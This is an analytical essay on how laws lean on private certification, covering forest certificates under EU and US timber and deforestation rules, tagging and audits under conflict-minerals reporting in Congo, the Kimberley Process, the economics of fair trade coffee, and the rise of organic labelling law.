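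Without the law, EU consumption and production of six of the commodities would cause about 248,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030, according to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union. The European Commission expects the law to prevent 208,000 hectares a year. If the two figures rest on similar assumptions, the law would have to prevent more than four fifths of the deforestation. That seems optimistic, because an importer can send deforestation-free soya to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

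Governments have started to prepare for the law. By February 2026, at least 25 producer countries were running more than 60 programmes linked to it, according to a Forest Trends report that the European Commission cites. Ghana has mapped thousands of cocoa farms and linked them to export records, and Honduras has shipped fully traceable coffee. Some of this work will last even if the EU delays the law again. But mapping farms does not by itself save forests, and the law does not yet apply, so nobody has measured its effect on them.

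### What a certificate counts for

An importer with certified wood still has to satisfy each of these laws, and the certificate helps to a different degree under each.

| Law | Legal weight of a private forest certificate |
|---|---|
| US Lacey Act, as amended in 2008 | Evidence of due care, with no immunity from liability |
| EU Timber Regulation, 2010 | Evidence in the operator's risk assessment, if the scheme meets set criteria |
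| Australia's Illegal Logging Prohibition Act, 2012 | Evidence in the importer's risk assessment, alongside anything else it ought to know |
| South Korea's timber law, as revised in 2017 | Officially recognised evidence that the timber is legal |
| EU Deforestation Regulation, 2023 | "Complementary information" in the operator's risk assessment |

The criteria under the Timber Regulation were fairly demanding. The EU's implementing rules said that operators may take a scheme into account when assessing and mitigating risk if, among other things, its published requirements cover the applicable law and a third party makes checks, including field visits, at least every 12 months. Soon after the regulation passed, consultants hired by a European timber trade federation compared the existing schemes with the regulation's requirements and found that none fully complied.

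FSC and PEFC both revised their rules in response and then asked for concessions in return. PEFC wanted the EU to treat approved certificates as proof of negligible risk. IKEA, a large buyer of certified wood, pressed for certification to count as an important part of due diligence. Their case was reasonable, because a company that has already paid an auditor to visit a forest doesn't want to pay for a second study of it, and officials in different countries may judge the same certificate differently.

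Only South Korea officially recognized the two schemes, FSC and PEFC, as evidence that timber is legal. In 2017 the Australian government proposed to treat timber certified under either scheme as compliant with its due diligence rules, mainly to save businesses money. The Senate rejected the plan after Forest Trends and other campaign groups objected that fraud was a "well-documented problem" even in the most robust schemes.

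### Why lawmakers would not trust the label

The campaigners had evidence from prosecutions under the Lacey Act. When Zeitlin and Overdevest wrote, the main suppliers in all the recent cases were "FSC-certified in some capacity". The phrase is loose, because a supplier can hold a certificate for one product line and sell illegal timber from another. But an importer who checked only for a certificate would have missed the illegal timber.

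In Romania, the timber company Holzindustrie Schweighofer held FSC chain-of-custody certificates while, according to a 2015 investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, it was buying illegally cut wood. FSC appointed a panel, put the company on probation, and cut ties with it in February 2017. This was a stronger sanction than any that Responsible Care imposed in its first decade. But FSC's auditors had failed to stop the purchases, and FSC cut ties more than a year after the campaigners published their findings.

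FSC has also set up an online platform where customers can check that the volumes sold match the volumes bought, and it has begun testing wood samples to verify their claimed species and origin. It also barred companies from using its trademark if they had handled no certified products since their last audit. These measures address the weakness of tracing wood one link at a time, though customers can detect false volumes only if companies enter their transactions on the platform.

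Fraud is one problem, but officials also make mistakes and accept forged papers. A certificate that ended an importer's liability would also change what importers want from a certifier. Importers can currently be prosecuted if certified wood turns out to be illegal, so a careless certifier puts them at risk. If certification guaranteed an exemption, the most lenient certifier would offer the same protection as the strictest, probably for less money. Forest Trends made a related point, arguing that companies had to keep investing in their own records.

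The European Commission takes the same position in its guidance for the Deforestation Regulation. Using a certified supplier does not give an importer a "green lane", and the importer remains liable if its due diligence falls short. The Commission also advises importers not to treat assurances from a scheme or its auditors as conclusive, and to hear from unions, smallholders and campaign groups where they reasonably can. Its concerns about private schemes include weak transparency, fraud in the chain of custody and, in some schemes, a lack of independent audits.

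Even an honest certificate often lacks the information the law requires. The camera-trap study suggests that certified concessions are better for large mammals on average, but a customs officer needs to know where the wood in a particular container came from. An "FSC Mix" product can contain wood from uncertified forests, while the Deforestation Regulation requires the importer to account for all the wood in the product. Some schemes also use mass balance, which lets a company mix certified and uncertified material and sell the same proportion as certified. The European Commission does not accept this if any of the material is of unknown origin.

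The rules on clearing forests differ too. ASI quotes an FSC rule against converting natural forest to plantations or other uses, except on a very limited part of a site where the change brings lasting conservation and social benefits and does not harm areas of high conservation value. The Deforestation Regulation has no such exemption for plots converted to farming, so a forester could comply fully with FSC's rules and still have produce that is illegal to sell in Europe.

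The EU has accepted an outside document as proof when a government backed it. Under the Timber Regulation, a FLEGT licence was enough on its own to prove that timber was legal. To issue one, a country had to agree a definition of legal timber with the EU, involve its own civil society, build a tracking system and submit to independent audits. Indonesia took nine years from the start of talks to its first licensed shipment in 2016. This suggests that lawmakers could trust a certificate if they had enough control over how it was made, but that few certifiers or governments would want to go through the process. Under the Deforestation Regulation, a FLEGT licence proves only that the wood is legal, so the importer must also show that it is deforestation-free.

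### What happened to the label

The area of certified forest grew faster after the American, European and Australian laws passed, according to Zeitlin and Overdevest, although it seemed to have peaked by the time they wrote. In Indonesia, the number of FSC-certified forest operations rose from 5 in 2007 to 34 in 2019, and their area more than tripled to about 2.5 million hectares. Foreign aid paid for some of that growth. Importers seem to have still found certificates useful, even without a guarantee, because a certificate makes their file look better to an inspector.

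FSC has since added the EU's requirements to its system through a voluntary Regulatory Module. Certificate holders can use it to collect coordinates and harvest dates, assess risk and keep wood from deforested land out of the supply chain. FSC commissioned ASI to compare the whole system with the European Commission's guidance. ASI found that ordinary FSC certification had gaps on six of the 21 points it examined, including the collection of coordinates and production dates, but that companies using the module were fully aligned.

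ASI was an awkward choice of assessor because FSC paid for the assessment and some of the points concerned the oversight of certifiers, which is ASI's own job. ASI also warns that its report "does not guarantee compliance" and that national authorities are responsible for enforcing the law. A company that buys the module will have better records to show an inspector, but buying it does not reduce the company's liability.

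## Conflict minerals: a binding duty to report that leaned on private tagging and audits

The American rule on conflict minerals requires companies listed in the United States to find out and report whether four metals in their products may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Congo) or its neighbours. Unlike the EU Deforestation Regulation, which will make it illegal to sell certain goods, the rule bans no sales, so a company that bought tin from a militia and truthfully reported it would have complied. Few companies can trace their metals back to the mine, so they rely on private schemes that tag bags of ore and audit smelters.

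The four metals are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Phone makers need tin for solder and tantalum for the parts that store electrical charge. Tungsten goes into drill bits and cutting tools, and gold into jewellery and electronics. Armed groups in eastern Congo profit from all four, mostly through extortion. They charge diggers a daily fee to enter a mine, and they charge traders and pit managers a monthly one.

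Congress ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study whether the rule made the region more peaceful. The last of its 18 reports on the subject, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), contains most of the available evidence. Experts told GAO that minerals pay for the fighting but are not its main cause, and that armed groups would find other money without them. One rebel group, M23, was earning about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods on foot through one border crossing.

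### One bag of ore

A bag of coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, might travel from a small Congolese mine to a phone like this:

1. Inspectors visit the mine and classify it as "green" if they find no conflict or child labour there. Ore from a green mine may be legally exported.
2. Diggers fill the bag, and an agent attaches a numbered tag that identifies the mine. The main tagging scheme in the region is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which tin and tantalum industry associations run.
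3. Traders sell the bag to an exporter, who ships it to a smelter abroad. The records of the tag show who has handled the ore.
4. The smelter processes the ore together with ore from other mines. Auditors for the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, examine how the smelter manages its purchases, and the smelter can use the tagging data to meet their requirements. If it passes, the initiative adds it to a public list.
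5. The tantalum passes through several component makers to the phone company. The company sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire, they question their own suppliers, and eventually someone names the smelter. The company then looks for that smelter on the list.

The tag follows the ore from the mine to the smelter, and the questionnaire traces it from the phone company back to the smelter. Checking there makes sense because there are far fewer smelters than mines. A Congolese official put the number of mines for the four minerals at 4,000 to 5,000 in that country alone. But the phone company still depends on a tag that a stranger attached in a remote and possibly dangerous place. If that person puts a genuine tag on a bag from the wrong mine, the smelter, its auditor and the phone company can all do their jobs properly and still be wrong about where the ore came from.

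The questionnaires have weaknesses too. A company may have around 1,000 suppliers, and some list every smelter they have ever dealt with, whether or not its metal went into that company's parts. GAO estimated that 42% of companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023 reported that some had not replied. Because smelters regard the origin of their ore as a trade secret, some audit programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover. A phone company can therefore know that its smelter passed without knowing whether the ore came from Congo.

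### The law came before the guidance

Congress banned illegal timber years after FSC began certifying forests, but on conflict minerals it acted first. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a July 2010 financial reform law, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to write a reporting rule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, agreed on voluntary guidance for mineral supply chains in 2011, and the SEC adopted its rule in August 2012.

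The OECD guidance has five steps. A company sets up a management system, identifies the risks in its supply chain, acts on them, arranges for independent audits of smelters, and reports every year. The guidance applies to any conflict zone and lets companies work with a supplier to reduce some risks before cutting it off.

Under the SEC's rule, a company must first decide whether any of the four metals is necessary to a product it makes or has made for it. If so, it must make a reasonable inquiry into the metal's country of origin. If it then has reason to believe that the metal may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence under a recognised national or international framework. The OECD's voluntary guidance became the usual way to meet this legal duty. GAO estimated that 94% of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023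 used it.

The SEC's explanatory text for the rule also told companies that they had reason to believe a supplier's statement about a smelter if a recognised industry group had designated the smelter "conflict-free" after an independent audit. European officials had been much more cautious about forest certificates, which they accepted only as one piece of evidence about risk. This is partly because the stakes were different. A company that relied on a bad smelter audit would file an inaccurate report, whereas a timber importer that relied on a bad certificate might have sold illegal wood.

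### The label the court struck out

The 2012 rule required some companies to state, in their reports and on their websites, that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Congress hoped that such statements would embarrass companies into buying more carefully. The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that requiring this statement violated companies' right to free speech, but rejected most of the other objections. The SEC then suspended the parts the court had found unconstitutional and kept the rest in force.

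SEC staff issued guidance the same month. Companies no longer had to label their products, and they needed a private audit of their report only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". This gave careful companies a reason to avoid the label, because using it meant paying for an audit. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, only seven submitted an audit. None of the 100 companies in GAO's random sample called its products conflict free.

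In those audits, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence in line with the framework and took the steps it described, so a company could pass without knowing which mines its suppliers used. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Department of Commerce assess the audits' accuracy and set standards for them. The department had not done so by February 2023.

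In April 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence part of the report. According to National Law Review, Michael Piwowar, then the acting SEC chairman, said that due diligence was meant to support the statements that the court had found unconstitutional. This is a reasonable legal argument, but due diligence was also the part of the rule most likely to reveal a problem in the supply chain. The announcement does not bind the commissioners, who can still bring a case. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* advised companies that the relief remained in effect, but that they still had to inquire into the country of origin and disclose what they found.

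Most companies have continued to attach the fuller report. *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, attributes this to habit and to confusion about how to apply the 2017 announcement. Someone in the industry told the congressional auditors that companies also feared losing customers. But the number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising slightly. Some companies stopped filing because they merged or left the stock market, and industry sources suspect that others stopped because they did not expect a penalty.

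### What companies found out

The reports show that companies can learn little from questionnaires and smelter lists. The table gives GAO's estimates for 2023, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The first column covers companies that made the initial inquiry, and the second covers those that carried out due diligence.

| What companies reported about their minerals | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
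|---|---|---|
| May have come from Congo or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| Did not come from the region | 15% | 0% |
| All from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

Companies were less certain after due diligence than before it, though not necessarily because they did it badly. A first inquiry may identify smelters that sometimes buy Congolese ore, and a closer look may show that nobody can connect a particular smelter's purchases to a particular product. In 2023, 63% of companies reached some preliminary conclusion after the first inquiry, 14 points more than in 2015. But customers usually can't find out from a manufacturer's report where the tin in a laptop came from.

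Only about 14 companies in the sample, 15% of those that carried out due diligence, could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. These few companies may have been unusually careful. But a company that found evidence that its minerals had financed armed groups would have had a strong reason to keep investigating, change suppliers or report that it could not tell. The reports are therefore a poor guide to how much money still reaches armed groups.

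### Europe puts the duty on importers

The EU's Conflict Minerals Regulation, agreed in 2017 and fully in force since 2021, covers the same four metals but applies to different companies. The duty falls on firms that import the ores, concentrates or processed metals into the EU (Brack, 2022, *Addressing deforestation through supply-chain regulations*). Small importers are exempt under thresholds that leave roughly the top 80% of imports covered. A company that imports finished phones has no duty under the regulation, even if the phones contain tantalum.

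Importers must follow the OECD's guidance, publish an annual report and have an independent auditor check their due diligence. They must also identify the smelters in their supply chain and check those smelters' practices, so the regulation also influences smelters outside Europe. The audit is compulsory, whereas almost no company in the United States now submits one. Like the American audit, it examines a company's procedures rather than its ore.

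Industry groups and governments can ask the European Commission to recognise their due diligence schemes. The Commission checks whether a scheme follows the OECD guidance and has procedures such as one for complaints from outsiders. As with timber, importers remain responsible for complying even if they belong to a recognised scheme.

Human Rights Watch warned in 2021 that the regulation would be no stronger than the schemes it relied on. Auditors in the gold trade often worked from a desk without visiting a mine, and the London Bullion Market Association had certified refineries linked to violence by mine guards in Tanzania and conflict-related abuses in Sudan. The association replied that it was committed to "continuous improvement". Human Rights Watch preferred the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance, a newer scheme for large mines that gives unions, communities and campaigners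 equal representation with companies and publishes detailed audits. Human Rights Watch issued its warning only months after the regulation took full effect, so it could assess the design but not yet the results.

### Violence moved towards the gold

GAO found no evidence that the American rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. The auditors used records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from July 2004 to December 2022. They compared districts likely to be strongly affected by the law with districts likely to be less affected, before and after Congress passed the law in July 2010. They controlled for factors including mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

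Violence spread in the affected districts that had small gold mines. In the average such district, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the years before the law. The auditors did not find a similar spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. They also compared the countries around Congo with other poor countries and concluded that the law had probably made no difference to violence in Congo's neighbors.

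Academic studies had already pointed in this direction. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found that the law had made armed groups more likely to loot and attack civilians in the period before 2013. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) found more battles, looting and violence against civilians in districts with an average number of gold mines. Jeffrey Bloem (2023) studied events through 2016 and estimated that the law had roughly doubled the probability of conflict.

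These researchers' explanations fit together fairly well. An armed group that can no longer tax a tin mine has to replace the income, which it can do by robbing villagers or fighting for a gold mine. Gold is a better source of money because it is easy to melt down, which destroys the evidence of where it came from. Much Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC's rule does not cover. Bloem suggests a third explanation, that some miners who lost their income joined armed groups. He found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited.

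The studies are weaker evidence of which policy caused the damage. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Like earlier researchers, the congressional auditors used the ban to identify the districts the American law affected most. Foreign buyers were also leaving the region at the time, so comparisons based on those districts capture the combined effect of the ban, the buyers' departure and the law. The SEC objected to some of the auditors' methods, and the auditors made adjustments that did not materially change their findings.

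Another complication is that M23's return in late 2021 caused a surge of violence in one affected province, for reasons that had little to do with American reporting rules. But this can't explain the results of Parker and Vadheim or of Bloem, because their data end years earlier.

Other evidence is more favourable to the law. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) started their analysis later, in 2014, when companies filed their first reports. After that, conflict became less likely in districts with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. The early losses may therefore have come from the ban and the rush of buyers out of the region, while reporting and the tagging that grew up around it may have helped at the mines they could reach. The US State Department similarly reported in 2017 that tagging and due diligence had reduced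 the presence of armed groups around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but had not reduced conflict around gold.

A 2020 study by the Project on Resources and Governance and others compared households near mines with and without tagging. People near tagged mines reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers and saw state mining agents more often, but did not feel safer. Some of the improvement at tin and tantalum mines may have come from mining companies that took over small sites and brought their own guards. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt found in 2019 that the growth of industrial mines reduced battles between armed groups.

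The evidence on violence is unfavourable to the law, but Congress had given it a very hard goal. Ethnic tension, corruption and neighbouring armies all help sustain the war, and experts told the congressional auditors that they would not expect a disclosure rule to reduce violence much by itself. The rule did lead companies to question suppliers and put pressure on smelters. Some also stopped buying from the region, which left many miners without work. In 2015 a Rwandan minister complained to Congress that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of conflict-free.

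### Real tags on the wrong ore

In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness alleged that ore from mines no inspector had validated, including some that armed groups occupied, was leaving North and South Kivu with ITSCI tags from validated mines. ITSCI rejected the allegations.

UN investigators have also found smugglers using tagging documents to pass off illicit ore as legal. In December 2023 they reported that due diligence for tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one part of North Kivu, where armed groups widely interfered in the mines. Six months later they reported that M23 and other groups still controlled the trade there and that some of the ore was going to Rwanda. Rwanda's recorded tantalum exports rose by 50% in 2023, as one would expect if Congolese ore were leaving under Rwandan papers, though the increase does not prove smuggling.

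Tagging schemes also collect incident reports. In one year, an organisation that supports tagging in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents and classed 159 of them as highly serious. In one case, according to a Congolese government agency, an armed group fired shots around a mine, burned down a mining policeman's house and kidnapped his wife and children. Supporters can cite such records as proof that the mines are monitored, while critics can cite them as proof that the mines are not safe enough to certify. The number of incidents isn't enough to decide who is right, because less careful monitoring would produce fewer reports.

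This kind of fraud is easy to commit at the mine and hard to detect from elsewhere, and many mines are remote or dangerous to visit. Congolese inspection teams reached only about two thirds of the country's small mines between 2017 and 2021, even though a mine's green status is supposed to last only a year. Between January 2021 and April 2023, researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo. They found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of the gold sites.

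Tagging can't cover most gold, because a smuggler can carry a valuable amount in a pocket and because taxes, fees and transport make legal export expensive. The campaign group IMPACT estimated that legally exporting gold from Congo's small mines cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province, while neighbouring Uganda had abolished its royalty on gold. UN investigators reported in 2019 that smugglers took most of the gold from these mines through neighbouring countries, usually to Dubai. Stricter paperwork for legal exporters would increase smugglers' advantage unless it also brought miners a better price.

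### Diamonds and the narrow definition

Certification of rough diamonds is compulsory but still misses much of the problem. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, participating governments require an official certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds that crosses their borders, and they forbid trading them with countries outside the scheme. Unlike forest owners, who can choose whether to seek FSC certification, diamond exporters cannot opt out.

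The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. That definition suited the civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, but it does not cover abuses by a government's own forces. In 2008 Zimbabwean soldiers killed diggers in the Marange diamond fields, and in 2011 the Kimberley Process allowed exports from Marange to resume. Global Witness, which had helped to create the scheme, left it that year. A Kimberley certificate can be accurate even if government soldiers used violence to control the mine.

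### The campaign to end the American rule

On 2 June 2026, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, argued in a letter to President Trump that the SEC's rule had driven American companies out of Central Africa and left the region's minerals to China. They asked him to determine whether recent peace agreements and other developments there justified terminating the rule, and at a minimum to revise or waive it (House Financial Services Committee, 2026).

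Their letter relies heavily on the finding that violence had not fallen, but leaves out the auditors' other conclusion, that the rule had encouraged companies to trace their minerals. The letter also states that companies have spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. Those figures come from a newspaper article published in 2015, the year after the first reports were due, so they are weak evidence of what the rule costs now.

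The law allows either request, under different conditions. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* explains that the president can end the reporting duty only by certifying to Congress that no armed groups are still directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. Evidence that the rule has failed is therefore also evidence against ending it this way. A waiver is much easier because the president only has to determine that it is in the interest of national security, but it can last no more than two years.

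Officials prepared such a waiver early in Trump's first term. The text in The Intercept's *Draft Presidential Memorandum Suspending Conflict Minerals Rule* would have suspended the rule for up to two years while the secretaries of state and the treasury proposed another way to cut the link between minerals and armed groups. Trump never signed it. Neither the White House nor the SEC appears to have acted on the 2026 letter yet.

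The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), which won the free-speech ruling, says it has also asked the Trump administration to consider ending the rule or to support its repeal. Huizenga had introduced a repeal bill, *H.R. 7085* (2026), in January, and the committee has sent it to the full House. If Congress passed it, the duty to report would end even if armed groups were still taxing the mines.

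## Fair trade stayed a label while organic became a legal term

Fair trade certifiers check what coffee growers earn, and organic certifiers check whether anyone sprayed the bushes. Shoppers can't tell either from the bag. Private groups wrote the original rules for both labels, but governments then took over the word "organic". In the EU and the United States, companies may now use it on food only if the food meets official rules. Most countries don't protect "fair trade" this way, so a supermarket can invent its own version.

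### What a fair trade buyer pays

A Dutch church group created the first fair trade coffee label in 1988, when coffee prices were low. Groups in other countries copied it, and in 1997 they formed the umbrella body now called Fairtrade International. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) describes how the system works for coffee. Small farmers join a democratically run organisation, usually a cooperative, which applies for a certificate. FLOCERT, a certification company that became independent of the umbrella body in 2004, inspects the cooperative and issues a certificate that usually lasts a year. Importers and exporters need certificates too. Inspection was free until 2004, but cooperatives have had to pay for it since then.

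A fair trade buyer pays at least a guaranteed minimum price, plus a premium that the growers vote on how to spend, for example on a school or better equipment. Washed arabica makes up more than 80% of Fairtrade coffee. Its minimum price rose from $1.80 to $2.00 a pound on 1 December 2026, while the premium stayed at 20 cents, according to Fairtrade International (2026). What this is worth to a cooperative depends on the market:

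1. Suppose the market price falls to $1.50. The buyer must pay the $2.00 minimum and the 20-cent premium, or $2.20 in all. The cooperative earns 70 cents a pound more than it would from an ordinary buyer.
2. Suppose the market price is $3.20. The minimum no longer matters, so the buyer pays $3.20 plus the premium, or $3.40. The cooperative earns 20 cents more.

The second case is closer to recent conditions. In the first three weeks of February 2026, the International Coffee Organization's price for the group of mild arabicas that includes most Central American coffee was between $3.13 and $3.39 (ICO, 2026). Fairtrade International notes that coffee has not fallen below $2.00 since March 2024, so the higher minimum costs buyers nothing for now.

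Unlike the minimum price, the premium is something buyers pay whatever the market does, and Fairtrade International left it unchanged. Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Minimum Price for Coffee* (2026) gives a good reason, that many farmers cared more about a stronger minimum. But a briefing by Fairtrade International (2026) also mentions the risks to demand and sales volumes. A voluntary scheme depends on buyers who can leave if it requires too much.

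### Bigger buyers and more labels

Fair trade began in small shops and spread to Starbucks, McDonald's and Walmart. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira report in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* that American sales grew by nearly 40% a year between 1999 and 2008. Large companies could buy far more coffee than the small shops, but they could also press for rules that suited them.

The movement split at the end of 2011, when its American certifier, Fair Trade USA, left the international body. Fair Trade USA wanted to certify coffee plantations and farmers outside cooperatives, which the international rules for coffee did not allow. Critics objected that small farmers would have to compete with plantations under the same name. Fair Trade USA answered that it could "extend the benefits of Fair Trade to millions more farmers and workers". This argument is serious, because plantation pickers may well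 be poorer than cooperative members. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, add that Fair Trade USA kept the same price rules when it loosened the rule on who could join.

Some retailers went further and wrote their own schemes, such as Whole Foods' "Whole Trade" label. In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's replaced the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with the words "Fairly Traded". Few shoppers would have noticed the difference between the two names. Growers had controlled the premium under Fairtrade, but under the new scheme they had to apply for the money to a foundation that Sainsbury's had set up.

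The same thing happened with forest labels and in-house cocoa programmes. There are now hundreds of voluntary sustainability standards (Marx and Otteburn, 2026, *How Due Diligence Transforms Private Sustainability Governance*). In *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, cites an official EU figure of 230 ecolabels. Almost half of them have very weak verification or none.

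Campaigners who once supervised these schemes are also tiring of the work. Interviewees for *Human Rights Due Diligence and Evolution of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* described "certification fatigue" among organisations that help monitor companies, a job they think public authorities would do better. Greenpeace International helped found the Forest Stewardship Council but left in 2018 because of disputes over the "FSC Mix" label.

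### What shoppers will pay for

In a 2006 American survey, more than 75% of coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair trade coffee. People tend to give the generous answer in surveys, so Hainmueller and colleagues tested how shoppers behaved in 26 New England supermarkets in 2008 and 2009.

The first experiment used the two best-selling fair trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. Half the stores put a fair trade label on the bins, and the others used a label of the same size and colour that only named the brand. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. The coffee and its price never changed, so any difference in sales came from the words on the label. Sales were almost 10% higher with the fair trade label.

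In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and told customers that the extra money supported fair trade. Sales of the coffee that went from $11.99 to $12.99 held fairly steady, but sales of the one that went from $10.99 to $11.99 fell by 30% as customers switched to cheaper coffee without the label.

Customers who already buy coffee at $12 a pound are probably more willing than most to pay for a good cause, so demand may be weaker in an ordinary discount store. Still, a 10% rise in sales gives a supermarket a good reason to stock fair trade coffee. It gives less reason to charge more for it, and before the experiment this chain charged the same for fair trade coffee as for similar coffee without the label.

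### How growers competed the benefit away

Limited demand matters because any cooperative that meets the standard can get a certificate. The certificate only lets it look for a fair trade buyer, and any certified coffee that fair trade buyers don't take goes to ordinary buyers at the ordinary price. De Janvry and colleagues cite an estimate that small producers who could qualify grow about seven times as much coffee as the fair trade market buys.

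De Janvry and colleagues put the consequence in a short formula:

*Benefit per pound certified = share sold as fair trade × (premium + any shortfall of the market price below the minimum) − cost of certification*

When certification is profitable, more cooperatives join. They compete for the same fair trade buyers, so each sells a smaller share of its coffee as fair trade. Cooperatives stop joining when they no longer expect to gain from it. For example, with a premium of 10 cents, a certification cost of 3 cents and a market price above the fair trade minimum, they break even when they sell 30% of their coffee as fair trade.

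De Janvry and colleagues tested this using records from 1997 to 2009 of a Central American association of about 100 coffee cooperatives. The association sometimes sold part of a single delivery as fair trade and the rest as ordinary coffee, so the researchers could compare prices for the same beans. They estimate that when the minimum price made no difference, the association sold about 32% as fair trade, close to the predicted 30%.

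The share fell to 13% in the worst of the coffee crisis of the early 2000s, just when the guarantee was worth most, and never rose above 28% in any full year. A cooperative with 100,000 pounds of certified coffee shows what this means at today's minimum price, if certification still costs 3 cents a pound:

| | Market at $1.50 | Market at $3.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra paid per pound sold as fair trade | 70 cents | 20 cents |
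| Amount sold as fair trade | 13,000 lb | 28,000 lb |
| Extra income | $9,100 | $5,600 |
| Cost of certification | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Gain per pound certified | 6.1 cents | 2.6 cents |

After costs, the association gained even less, an average of 2.5 cents a pound over the 13 years, worth $20 to $50 a year to the median Guatemalan coffee grower. Between 2005 and 2009, the cooperatives lost 1.2 cents a pound.

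De Janvry and colleagues conclude that the extra money went largely to certifiers. That fits the last five years, but over the whole period the cooperatives kept more than half of it, partly because certification was free before 2004. Paying for certification may also be a reasonable decision for a cooperative that loses money on it in good years, because it serves as insurance, giving the cooperative somewhere to sell when prices collapse. But neighbouring cooperatives have certified too, and there are too few fair trade buyers for all of them.

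Growers gained little from fair trade even though the label was accurate about each bag. De Janvry and colleagues saw little sign of improper certification and found that buyers paid what the rules required.

### Who gained in Costa Rica

Dragusanu and colleagues found a somewhat better result in Costa Rica, where they followed 329 coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. Cooperatives there said they often turned to fair trade when they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise, so a simple comparison with uncertified mills would make certification look worse than it is. The researchers instead followed each mill over time and found that when the minimum price was above the market price, certified mills charged more, earned more and were less likely to close.

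For each cent by which the guaranteed fair trade price exceeded the ordinary price, certified mills received only 0.11 cents more on average, which suggests that they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as fair trade. So two research teams using different methods in different countries found the same excess of certified coffee.

Household surveys from 2001 to 2009 show who received the money. The table compares a district that has an average level of fair trade exports to one that has none.

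| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | Up 2.2% |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | No detectable effect |
| Intermediaries, such as transporters and traders | 6% | Down 2.6% |

Intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, so fair trade moved some money from richer people to poorer ones. But it had no measurable benefit for the pickers, the poorest and largest group, even though American fair trade products carried official marketing text promising to "directly support a better life for farmers and farm workers". The researchers also found no benefit to schooling, although Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships. Children of intermediaries became 7.3 percentage points less likely to attend high school, probably because their parents had lost income.

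Defenders can fairly reply that these are short-run effects. Certified importers must also offer growers contracts of at least a year and credit before the harvest, which may matter more over a decade than a few cents a pound. Some critics argue that higher coffee prices harm farmers in the long run by keeping them in coffee when they should move to something more profitable. *Fair Trade, Diversification and Structural Change* answers that poor farmers who lose fair trade will still lack credit and protection against risk, which makes it hard to move into anything else.

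It is harder to judge whether scale justified Fair Trade USA's plan to admit plantations. Cooperatives with unsold certified coffee need large buyers, but the plan also added sellers, and existing growers gain only if demand grows faster than supply.

### Organic farmers ask for a law

Organic farmers also started with private rules. The Soil Association, a British charity, published its first standards in 1967, and California Certified Organic Farmers began certifying its members in 1973. Some American states then passed organic laws, which differed from one another, while other states had none.

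This became a serious problem when demand grew. In 1989 a television report about Alar, a chemical used on apples, sent worried parents looking for organic fruit. Honest growers were competing with sellers who labeled ordinary produce as organic, and state inspectors could do little about fraud that began in another state. The growers wanted one definition of organic that everyone had to follow.

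Congress made "organic" a legal term in the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, which was meant to set national standards, assure consumers that the word had a consistent meaning and make trade between states easier. In 1997 the Department of Agriculture published draft rules that left room for genetically modified crops, irradiation and sewage sludge as fertiliser. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile. The final rules of 2000 excluded all three practices and took full effect in October 2002. The EU moved faster, regulating organic crops in 1991 and livestock in 1999.

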